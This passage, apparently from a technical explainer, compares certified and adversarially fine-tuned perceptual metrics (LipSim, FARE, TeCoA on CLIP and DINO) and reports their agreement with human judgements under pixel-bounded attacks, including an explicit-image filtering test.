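The radius $R$ is a pixel L2 norm, the measure that embedding distance was supposed to improve on, and it is small. The version of LipSim with the best certified scores at the smallest radius agrees with people on 82.9% of NIGHTS triplets. Its agreement is certified on 66.4% of triplets for perturbations with a norm of up to 36 on the 0–255 scale, on 44.9% for up to 72, and on 23.5% for up to 108. A norm of 108 is less than a fifth of the smallest L2 bound that Laidlaw and colleagues used for the images they showed to viewers.

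The guarantee for a single image and its altered version runs out almost as soon. The relation between cosine and Euclidean distance for vectors of length 1 gives

$$d_{\cos}(x, x+\delta) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

At a norm of 1, where DreamSim's distance averaged 0.6, the guarantee limits the distance to 0.5. At a norm of 2, or 510 on the 0–255 scale, the limit is 2, the largest possible cosine distance. Beyond that point the guarantee rules out nothing, although changes of that size are still barely visible. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel produces a norm of several thousand on the 0–255 scale, far outside the range the guarantee covers.

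LipSim is more robust in practice than it is guaranteed to be. Its distances stayed close to zero under the direct attack with norm 1, and its judgements still matched people's on 61.8% of triplets at norm 3. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* later tested two fine-tuned versions of LipSim and found 46.6% and 53.1% at the same norm. The tradeoff is a lower score without an attack, 85.6% compared with DreamSim's 96.2%.

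### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP and DINO

The other remedy starts from an existing encoder and trains it on attacked images, without a guarantee. A method called FARE repeats these steps:

1. Take a photograph $x$ and its embedding $\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)$ under the original encoder.
2. Search within an L-infinity bound for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's output furthest from that embedding:

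$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2.$$

3. Adjust the new encoder to reduce this largest distance.

FARE needs neither labels nor captions, so it works on DINO as well as CLIP. A related method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to match attacked images with captions that name their ImageNet class. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* applied both methods with a bound of 4 levels and measured how well the encoders agreed with people, without fitting them to any human judgements. In the table, ViT and ConvNeXt are network designs, and the attacks have an L-infinity bound of 4 levels.

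| Encoder | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 85.1 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 0.1 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) with FARE | 90.6 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 19.3 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) with TeCoA | 91.9 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 27.8 |
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
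| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |

Fine-tuning raised agreement on clean images in every case, which is surprising because adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean images. It also reduced the same CLIP models' accuracy on clean images when they classified objects. The paper suggests that training against faint noise suppresses features that mean nothing to people, but this remains a hypothesis. DINO gained only 0.7 points on NIGHTS, where it was already strong, and 2.9 on BAPPS.

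The robustness also extends to L2 attacks, which the training did not include. At an L2 norm of 3, DINO with FARE scored 73.2% on NIGHTS, compared with 1.3% for ordinary DINO. To check that their attacks weren't failing, the researchers ran more attack steps, which hardly lowered the scores, and tried a method that uses no gradients, which did no better.

The remedy is much less complete on BAPPS, where scores of 19% to 28% under attack mean that the attacker still reversed most of the judgements. This matters because BAPPS is closer than NIGHTS to the faint changes that a threat model covers.

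When Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned DINO with a related method, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack on embedding distance rose from 1% to 73%. Under an attack on the classifier's output, accuracy was only 2%. So even when an encoder's embeddings move much less under attack, the small remaining movement can be enough to change a label.

### Whether robustness also repairs the missed changes

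Reducing an encoder's largest sensitivity can indirectly help with missed changes. In the two-pixel example, the defender had to set the bound at 10 to include the invisible pattern, which allowed both pixels to brighten by ten levels. Suppose training reduces the encoder's first output from $5(a-b)$ to $a-b$ and leaves the second unchanged. The invisible pattern is then at a distance of 2, so the defender can lower the bound to 2, and both pixels can brighten by at most two levels.

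This works only if the encoder responds at least a little to the visible change. If it ignores brightening, no bound on embedding distance limits how much an image can be brightened. Neither FARE's objective nor the Lipschitz inequality penalises an encoder for ignoring a visible change, and an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would be 1-Lipschitz. LipSim's training makes this problem worse for colour, because it teaches the encoder to give similar embeddings to a photograph and a copy with distorted colours.

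Experiments show that the FARE version of CLIP partly corrects the mismatch between embeddings and what people see. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* started from a grey image and adjusted it until its CLIP embedding resembled that of a chosen photograph, much as other researchers had made model metamers. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP but showed recognisable content from the photograph with FARE. However, a recognisable reconstruction can still differ from the photograph in ways anyone would notice when comparing the two, and these results are a handful of pictures without ratings from viewers.

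A test on filtering explicit photographs measured a related failure. The filter labels a photograph by finding the most similar embedding among 1,500 labelled images. The attacker adds noise of at most 8 levels to an explicit photograph to bring its embedding close to those of harmless pictures. If the attack succeeds, the encoder assigns a small distance to an explicit photograph and a harmless picture that anyone could tell apart.

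| Encoder | Explicit images recognised, no attack | Explicit images recognised, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4% | 67.1% |

FARE prevented most of these false matches. But the attacker had to stay within a pixel norm, so the result shows only that faint noise can no longer easily move an image's embedding close to that of a very different image. An attacker limited only by embedding distance could make much larger pixel changes. TeCoA's lower score without an attack also suggests that robust training can make an encoder worse at distinguishing visibly different images, even though TeCoA has the best scores on NIGHTS.

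Nobody appears to have tested the repair directly, which would require running an attack bounded by a robust encoder's distance and showing viewers the results. DINO fine-tuned with FARE would be a natural first choice of encoder, since ordinary DINO's distances already agree well with human judgements and the fine-tuning needs no labels.
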